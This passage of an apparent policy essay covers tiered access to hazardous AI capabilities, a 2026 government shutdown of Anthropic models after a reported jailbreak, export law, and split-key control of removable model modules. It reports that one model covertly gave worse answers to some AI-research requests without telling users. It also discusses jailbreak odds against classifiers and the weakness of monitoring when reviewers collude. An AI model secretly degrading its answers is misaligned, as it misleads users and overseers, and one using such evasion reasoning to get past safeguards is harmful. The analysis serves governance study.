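By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs every time a person looks at this data and does not train models on it.

The rule has a significant exception. Organisations already exempt from data retention can use the programme's models for internal work without Anthropic keeping their prompts. Automated filters can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators have no record to search later, which matters most when the user has permission to write exploits.

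Anthropic plans to replace this exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, automated monitoring will run on it, and the customer's own staff will normally review anything suspicious. This keeps confidential code private from Anthropic. The system should work well against a stolen account or a rogue junior employee, but less well if the reviewers are involved in the misuse.

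Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. Some limits apply automatically. For example, if an organisation exceeds its seat limit on the developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic's guidance describes no appeal to anyone outside the company, although a rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

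### Glasswing partners and biologists

Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, includes organisations that joined Project Glasswing before the current application process existed. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to give a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the project grew from about 50 partners to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. Existing members move to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

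Biologists got access later. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, even under its discounted plan for scientists, while it set up an access programme with the US government. The Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants by the launch of Mythos 5.1 in September. It was invitation-only at the time, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November, Anthropic had expanded it, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply.

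Participants get Mythos with filters designed for professional research and development. Biologists are harder to vet in one respect than penetration testers, who can show that a system's owner has agreed to the attack. Nobody can consent for everyone a pathogen might infect, so reviewers have to rely more on the laboratory's safety practices and the purpose of the research.

### Using Mythos through a product

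Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2 and lets customers use some of the model's cybersecurity skill without direct access to it. The product scans a codebase for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version of the model states that all customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. They don't have to join the Cyber Verification Program.

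This approach restricts the task instead of the user. A customer who can't prompt Mythos freely can't easily ask it to turn a flaw into a working attack. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the provider still has to care whose code customers scan. The extra risk is probably modest, because ordinary Fable has been able to look for flaws in source code since September.

### OpenAI's schemes

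OpenAI also has separate arrangements for the two fields. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company gives its unrestricted cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, and calls it similar to Anthropic's.

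OpenAI may control access to dangerous capabilities through separate models as well as filters. Anthropic's benchmark table for Mythos 5.2 lists GPT-6 Cyber separately from OpenAI's general model. The name alone doesn't show whether OpenAI trained it differently or only changed its safeguards.

For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers vetted customers a less restricted version of its services. It is open only to selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI, so independent researchers do not qualify. Before granting access, OpenAI considers governance and safety indicators, including an institution's biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for legitimate researchers, and describes its approach as conservative.

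This kind of vetting works only while the developer hosts the model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not check each user. Instead, it tried to weaken the model's hacking skills for everyone.

### The ideas behind trusted access

Wybitul proposed a general version of these schemes in 2025. A classifier assigns each of the model's answers to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the user sees the answer only if their verified credentials match that category. Access therefore doesn't depend on guessing a person's intentions from the wording of a question. Anthropic's programmes work in much the same way but use a few broad tiers instead of detailed categories.

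Wybitul also proposes putting part of the filter inside the model. Small expert modules, trained with gradient routing, would handle the risky categories, and the system would use them to detect when an answer draws on hazardous knowledge. This would avoid the gap in ability between a separate classifier and the model it guards. This part of the proposal is theoretical. It uses modules mainly to recognise hazardous answers, whereas GRAM uses them to remove the hazardous skill.

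Another idea, differential access, is that developers should deliberately give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to more dangerous ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders. They would choose those defenders by weighing how securely each could use the model against how much other people depend on the systems that defender protects.

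The main argument for giving defenders access is that withholding a capability from everyone doesn't keep it from attackers for long. They can steal a model or wait for an open one to catch up, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with Mythos 5 within months. Defenders without access in the meantime would lose the chance to fix their software first.

Anthropic's arrangements fit this approach fairly well. All users can look for flaws in source code, verified professionals can confirm and exploit them, and a few organisations can attack critical systems with permission. But the two criteria for choosing defenders often conflict. A small hospital may badly need protection but have no staff who could use Mythos safely. Its own account would do little good, and it would benefit more if the companies that write and maintain its software had access.

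### Complaints and replies

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash when researchers learned that Fable would pass biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions to an older model. Anthropic replied that it knew the filters were too broad. It wrote in August that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined them. This is a reasonable defence of the launch, and the company did then loosen the filters. But a drug developer who hasn't been accepted into the life sciences programme still can't use Fable for virology, toxicology or molecular design.

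A more serious complaint, described in DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, was that Fable deliberately gave worse answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user. Anthropic then switched to visible fallbacks. Researchers who can see that a weaker model answered can try another tool rather than risk drawing the wrong conclusion from a bad result. Even visible fallbacks can affect an experiment, and IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record each one, along with the exact model version.

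Security experts criticised the arrangement for different reasons. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, who argued that "constraints at the interface don't change the underlying math" and that attackers would go after the capability itself. Douglas McKee of the security firm Rapid7 wanted Anthropic to keep giving Mythos to more vetted defenders so that they could keep pace with attackers. A removable module would address Rubin's objection to putting the switch in the filters, but not McKee's concern about who gets access.

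Access is also unequal between countries and between large and small users. At first, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Free users can't join the cyber programme, and independent researchers can't apply for the tier that allows exploit writing. A small testing firm can qualify only if it holds a recognised credential, or if it has been registered for at least a year and has at least two certified testers. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations in the United States and abroad.

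Any vetting would create some of this inequality, because established organisations have more evidence to show. Excluding independent researchers from the higher tiers is more of a choice, since many of them have public records of finding flaws, which are better evidence of their work than a company registration.

### Filters and modules compared

A provider could run the same vetting programmes with a GRAM-style module in place of the filters. The two kinds of switch differ in these ways:

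| | Switch in the filters | Switch in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A successful jailbreak | Gives the user the full skill | Gives the user only what the core can do |
| Harmless requests | The filter stops some by mistake | Nothing stops them, but specialist answers get worse |
| Changing what is restricted | Retrain a small classifier | Pretrain the model again |
| Extra computing | Classifiers on the traffic, plus a fallback model | A more complicated training run and slightly larger models |
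| Outside testing | Possible through the ordinary service | Needs the weights, and ideally the training records |

Jailbreaks are the best argument for a module. After the government-ordered suspension in June, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique behind that order in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, that many blocked requests should attract attention, which is why filters depend on logs and on the power to close accounts. If a module could remove the skill itself, the developer would not need to block every attempt, but nobody has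 shown that this works for cybersecurity.

Filters and modules are harder to compare on false refusals. On the coding tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. The filters therefore lowered Fable's score by about five points, some of them perhaps on security tasks that the filters were meant to catch. A module wouldn't cause ordinary coding requests to be refused as attacks. But switching it off would weaken answers for every unvetted user who needed the specialist knowledge, including a medical student with a question about a virus, and there would be no natural point to tell the user that a better answer exists. With a filter, the provider can write an exception for the student.

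Filters are also **more precise within a field**. The three cyber tiers distinguish confirming a flaw from exploiting it, and exploiting ordinary software from attacking a power grid. A single cybersecurity module could not make these distinctions, because all three tasks draw on much of the same knowledge. A provider that used modules would still need filters for vetted users, or have to trust those users with the whole field.

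With either switch, the developer can quickly admit or exclude one customer through an account setting. Changing what the switch blocks takes longer. Anthropic spent several weeks on its August revision of the biology filter. Its staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and tested it. With a module, the developer would have to do similar work on the labels and then pretrain the whole model again.

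Cost probably won't decide between the two arrangements. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetted users don't pay more per token for looser filters. Both arrangements also need people to check applications, investigate suspicious activity and answer customers who think they have been wrongly refused.

Outside testing is easier with filters. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two organisations to attack the cybersecurity filters and also had the testing firm Gray Swan run automated attacks. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Such testers need little more than an account, and others can repeat their work on the public service.

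## What happened when a government ordered access cut off?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two strongest models three days after their launch. Officials did this with a letter threatening penalties, without having any control over Anthropic's servers or weights.

### From launch to shutdown and back

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more loosely filtered version for vetted organisations. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

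At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

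Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that people sign up for such services with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped an American from passing the models' answers to a foreigner.

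Part of the difficulty was the deadline. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). With more time, a provider could ask for identity documents, as Anthropic now does for its cybersecurity programme, though asking all of Fable's users would be a much larger job.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter didn't mention Fable, so the version with the looser filters came back first. That makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the dangerous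 skills, because Mythos had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could open a Fable account and try to get past its safeguards.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so the restored model is slightly less useful to customers.

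In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. But Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing it and did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

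### Two accounts of the trigger

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so the warning was hard for officials to dismiss.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks called the jailbreak serious and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that when the company refused, it reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

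On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had supplied only verbal evidence, that the jailbreak was narrow, and that it exposed nothing unique to Mythos. The company later tested whether older and weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Several found the same software flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

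The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, though most of it comes from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has offered less evidence for its view. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he attributed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two positions are compatible, because strong safeguards can still be inadequate for a very dangerous model, but officials have not publicly explained how strong the safeguards needed to be.

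The government's claim that Anthropic refused to act has some support. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That doesn't show how much evidence came with the requests, or whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem first.

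A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos, whose approved users already had looser filters. Semafor reported a second concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" in his June 26 letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Diversion occurs when a product ends up with someone other than its approved user, which better filters on Fable would not prevent.

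Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June, though they would still have needed someone independent to do the scoring.

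### Is sending a prompt an export?

The US controls products with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations. Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them under a 2018 law. BIS normally publishes lists of controlled items, but it can act faster by confidentially notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce had never used one so broadly before.

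BIS can issue the letter without most of the usual checks. It doesn't have to invite public comment, and Kessler told the committee that BIS didn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied worldwide, with the same restrictions for a British hospital as for a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for fearing military intelligence use, but calls a worldwide ban on this ground unprecedented.

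The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Canada. But the rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the code.

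Two legal analyses disagree about how much this matters. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, that the government's authority was at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which examines the published text, is more sceptical.

They largely agree about the weights, the most natural thing for export law to control. But Fable's weights stayed on the servers, so controlling them would have affected only the foreign employees who worked with them directly.

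Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay differ more about the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein argues that this could cover an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon. The Harvard essay concedes that a user certainly receives the answer, which would settle whether there was a release. But it objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any category of answer, and didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help develop.

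That leaves access to the running model, which the letter restricted. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export. He suggests that Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't be relied on to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend partly on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce might reply that foreign companies can train a rival on a model's answers, and so take some of the technology without seeing the weights. But the rule on deemed exports explicitly excludes compiled programs, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

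Mayer Brown adds that BIS concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and that all three opinions were still on its website. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power, although Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

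The sceptics have the better case against the letter Lutnick sent. Rozenshtein's argument about answers would be more useful to the government if the order were narrower, for example if it required a licence only for supplying working exploits for controlled systems.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. On June 23, it sued, asking a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order, which had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its lawyers argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so the judge never ruled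 on whether using a model is an export.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". While the legal question is undecided, that threat is credible because few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that question.

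### OpenAI and the voluntary delay

OpenAI's experience that month shows how much a government can achieve without ordering a company to act. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

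OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary but disliked it. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to thorough safety testing but wrote on X, according to DW, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

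The White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives the release date as July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. The public waited almost as long for GPT-5.6 as for Fable's return, even though OpenAI had received only a request and Fable's developer an order. OpenAI's delay did less harm because nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6. Outsiders also had less to challenge, because the government had made no formal decision that a customer could take to court.

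### The Pentagon dispute and the NSA

In another dispute that year, the government wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work.

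The government did not apply the ban evenly. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview anyway. The agency evidently found the model's hacking ability too useful to give up.

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributes this to the export controls, not to the Pentagon's designation. An editor at The Economist, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams had lost a model they used to find weaknesses in its own networks by attacking them. The NSA may have kept access to earlier versions.

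The order was supposed to keep Mythos, a hacking tool, away from foreign intelligence services, but an American intelligence service lost access because Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. The order did not bar US citizens from using Mythos. A full shutdown was hard to avoid for Fable, which had a huge number of anonymous users. Mythos had about 200 customers, all known to the company, so Anthropic might have been able to shut it down more selectively with a few days' notice.

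The courts have split over the supply-chain designation. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her finding that officials had no "articulable basis" for believing the company would sabotage its model. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled in a separate case that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. In October, Anthropic asked that court to reconsider.

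The fear of sabotage matters for any switchable model. A military customer that relies on a hosted module has to trust the developer not to turn it off during a disagreement. If the developer hands the module over instead, it has to trust the customer to use it only as agreed.

### Who could turn access on or off

The events of 2026 gave each party a chance to use whatever control it had:

| Party | What it did | Source of its power | What it could not do |
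|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic disabled both models within hours and later restored them. OpenAI limited a launch. | Control of the weights, servers and accounts | Lawfully serve foreigners without Commerce's permission |
| Government | Commerce forced the shutdown and approved the first organisations to return. The White House delayed GPT-5.6. | Licences, penalties and informal pressure | Operate the switch itself |
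| Cloud host | Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak. Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited for Anthropic to restore Fable on their platforms. | Ownership of the machines and access to officials | Bring the models back without Anthropic |
| Customer | Legion sued. The Pentagon stopped buying. | The courts and its own budget | Keep a hosted model running |

A cloud host could presumably refuse to run a model on its own machines, but in June the hosts followed Anthropic's decisions. Amazon had far more influence through its warning to the government than through its data centres.

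Commerce's power also depended on Anthropic keeping the model's weights private. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

### Would removable modules have allowed a narrower order?

Suppose Anthropic had trained its model with a cybersecurity module and deleted the module from the copy that served Fable's users. Mythos customers would have used a second copy that still had it.

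Commerce could then have restricted only the second copy on June 12. Anthropic would have had to check the staff of about 200 organisations it had already vetted. It would not have needed to know the nationality of every Fable user, because none of them could have reached the module. Most people would have kept the model they used for essays, spreadsheets and ordinary programming.

This would have worked only if officials had trusted the public copy. Fable's filters were already supposed to separate hacking from everything else, and the government issued the order because it no longer believed that they did. Officials would have wanted evidence that the core couldn't hack, and the results from GRAM and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that such evidence would have been hard to provide.

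The jailbreak itself weakens the case for modules. If Anthropic is right that much less capable models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, a core that was excellent at programming probably could too, without a jailbreak. Officials who found that level of skill unacceptable would have had to restrict the core as well. A module would have helped more if their real fear was that the next jailbreak would expose advanced skills that only Mythos had, and if training had actually put those skills in the module.

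Modules would have solved only part of the legal problem. An order could name a module precisely, because a module is a definite set of weights. But customers would still use it remotely, so lawyers would still argue over whether access is an export. Modules also wouldn't have obliged Lutnick to write a narrower order. He could have given Anthropic two weeks to improve its classifier, which is roughly how long the eventual solution took, or restricted only certain kinds of answer, but he chose to restrict two whole models for all foreign nationals.

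The most likely benefit of a switchable module is speed. Anthropic had to train and test a new classifier before Fable could return, whereas it could have taken a ready-made module out of service the same evening and left the rest of the model running. However, the June shutdown affected so many customers and foreign allies that both sides wanted to end it quickly. If only a few hundred security teams had lost a module, the government would have been under much less pressure to restore their access.

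## Who should hold the key, and what would a licensing regime need?

A removable module puts much of a model's specialist knowledge of one hazardous field into a single file, which somebody has to guard. In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues built, each module has 49.2 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief could copy that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in about eight seconds. A commercial module would be larger, roughly 120 gigabytes for a trillion-weight model if it made up the same share of the weights, about 6%. Because that is about a sixteenth of the whole model, a company that limits outgoing traffic to slow down thieves would have about a sixteenth as long to notice the theft of a module as the theft of the whole model.

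A leaked module is of little use without its own core, because it works on the numbers that core produces, and those mean something different in every model. A leak is therefore most dangerous when the matching core is public, as it would be if a developer published the core and kept the modules for vetted customers. One stolen module would then be enough to restore the skill on every downloaded copy. It is safer to destroy the modules that fit a published core and serve vetted customers from a separate training run, but the second run uses up much of the saving that makes GRAM attractive.

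Filters leave no small file to steal. The thief has to copy the whole model, but then has every skill in it.

### Locking the module

A developer can encrypt the module, which scrambles the file so that nobody can use it without a key, a very long random number. The key can then go only to machines that have shown what they are running:

1. The developer encrypts the module during training and keeps the key on separate machines, called a key service.
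2. A server that needs the module starts a secure enclave and sends the key service an attestation of its software and weights.
3. The key service compares the attestation with a list of approved set-ups. If it finds a match, it sends the key in a form that only that enclave can read.
4. The enclave decrypts the module in protected memory and runs it only for approved accounts. After a fixed time, such as a day, it has to erase the key and ask again.

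Companies already use the components of this scheme to protect other secrets, but the GRAM experiments did not test the scheme itself. It should stop an employee who can read the storage disks but not the enclave's memory. An employee who can add a set-up to the approved list could still bypass it, so the list needs as much protection as the key.

The developer is harder to lock out. Every checkpoint from the training run contains the module, and auditors need those checkpoints to replay the run. If the developer keeps one unencrypted copy, it can turn the module on even if the key service refuses. An outside key holder would want encryption to start with the first checkpoint, and would still have to trust the developer that no unencrypted copy exists.

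### Three holders out of five

An organisation that holds the whole key can turn the module on alone. To prevent this, the developer can split the key into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic has trained a virology module and wants any three of five holders to be able to unlock it. The key is 42, and the developer picks two more numbers at random, 3 and 2, to make a formula:

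share of holder x = 42 + 3x + 2x²

| x | Holder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 47 |
| 2 | CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | 56 |
| 3 | METR, the independent evaluator | 69 |
| 4 | Amazon, as cloud host | 86 |
| 5 | The UK's AI Security Institute | 107 |

Anthropic, CAISI and METR can recover the key by calculating 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42. METR, Amazon and the British institute get the same answer from 10 × 69 − 15 × 86 + 6 × 107. Two holders can't recover the key, because many curves of this kind pass through any two points and each gives a different key. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key. They can also combine the shares inside an enclave, so that no person sees the result.

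Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom can use it together, protects against both theft and unavailable holders. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves collect at least three shares is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a key kept in one place. If each holder has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that at least three answer in that time is 99%. It would fall to 59% if all five were needed.

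The assumption that these five holders are independent is doubtful. Any three of them can secretly agree to turn the module on, which allows ten possible combinations, and four of the five are American. The US government could press the other three American holders to cooperate with CAISI, as it pressed Anthropic in June, and Amazon already has a stake in Anthropic. A scheme that requires three of five holders to agree may in practice have one decision-maker, so the designers should choose holders so that no single government or group of business partners can control three shares.

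That would mean more foreign holders, and US export rules can treat handing over a decryption key like handing over the controlled technology it unlocks. If the Commerce Department put the module on its control list, sending shares of the key abroad might need a licence.

When the holders disagree, the middle one decides the outcome, because it takes three refusals to keep the module off. In a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, the developer alone could not keep a module from the military, and the military would have to persuade three holders to get it. But whoever runs the servers can always turn the module off, because a server can stop using its key. Splitting the key therefore stops any one party from turning the module on, but it does not protect customers from losing access, as Fable's users did in June.

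Emergencies call for different rules for switching a module on and switching it off. If a laboratory needs the virology module during an outbreak, three holders have to be reachable, even at a weekend, with working equipment. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's addresses, has a similar rule for the master key of the domain name system, and in February 2020 it had to postpone a key ceremony by several days because a safe would not open. If the module is already on and someone is misusing it, waiting for three holders could be dangerous. One sensible rule would let any one holder pause the module for 72 hours, after which it would come back on unless two others agreed to extend the pause. The rule would also have to limit repeated pauses, or one holder could keep the module off indefinitely.

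Five organisations holding the key together can't vote on every customer. Anthropic aims to decide the simplest applications to its cyber programme within two days, and a committee of companies and governments would struggle to match that. The holders could instead approve the serving software, the conditions for access and the list of permitted uses, and the developer could apply those rules to individual accounts.

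A group of holders could control filters in the same way. The serving software would loosen the filters for an account only if three of the five holders had signed the change. This would restrain a rogue employee about as well as a split key does. It would not stop someone who stole the weights, because they could run the model without the filters. If the stolen model were a GRAM model with encrypted modules, the thief would still need the keys to use those modules.

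### Who should control the switch?

Developers have the best practical claim to the key. They know the model, see the traffic and can close an account within minutes, while a regulator may hear of an attack days later. But they also have a product to sell, which gives them reasons to approve large customers too readily and to turn away competitors or unprofitable researchers. Representative Sara Jacobs made the usual objection in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, and its allies took the same view in a September letter to Senate leaders, asking for binding government standards and mandatory audits by independent bodies (ARI, 2026).

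Unlike a company, a government has secret intelligence about who is planning an attack, can punish people who misuse a skill, and can be voted out. But it also wants to use the skill itself. The agency that decides which companies may have a hacking module answers to the same president as the agencies that hack. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the main bills before Congress, defines catastrophic risk to exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." An official who turned on a module for a federal agency would therefore create no catastrophic risk under the bill, as long as the agency acted lawfully.

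Political favouritism is a danger even if officials never use the module. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued days before the June order that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment had found unacceptably risky. As Rozenshtein recounts, Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Foreign users would have the least protection, since they don't vote in the country that holds the key. A hospital in Kenya might lose a virology module because of a trade dispute unrelated to its use of the module.

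An independent body would neither sell the skill nor use it. Senator Adam Schiff favours something close to this in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he calls truly independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. But the monitors need money, experts and access, and whoever supplies these gains some influence over them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a rule requiring assessment before release is only effective to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

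Joint control makes it harder for any one party to abuse the module. A government that wants it for surveillance, for example, also has to persuade a company and a foreign institute. The main weakness of joint control is that it blurs responsibility, because if a vetted laboratory misuses the module, each holder can blame the others for approving the laboratory. Joint control could also end up limited to large organisations, none of which has any reason to speak up for a small testing firm or a university in a poor country.

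On these arguments, the best arrangement would divide the decisions. The developer would manage accounts, several holders from different countries would have to agree before a module could run at all, and a government could order a pause, which a court would then review. At least one holder should represent the people applying for access. This system is more complex than a chatbot company would choose, and it is justified only for a module that adds serious danger. If a good programmer or a biology textbook could supply the same help, delaying and excluding applicants would do more harm than it prevented.

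### What a licence would have to settle

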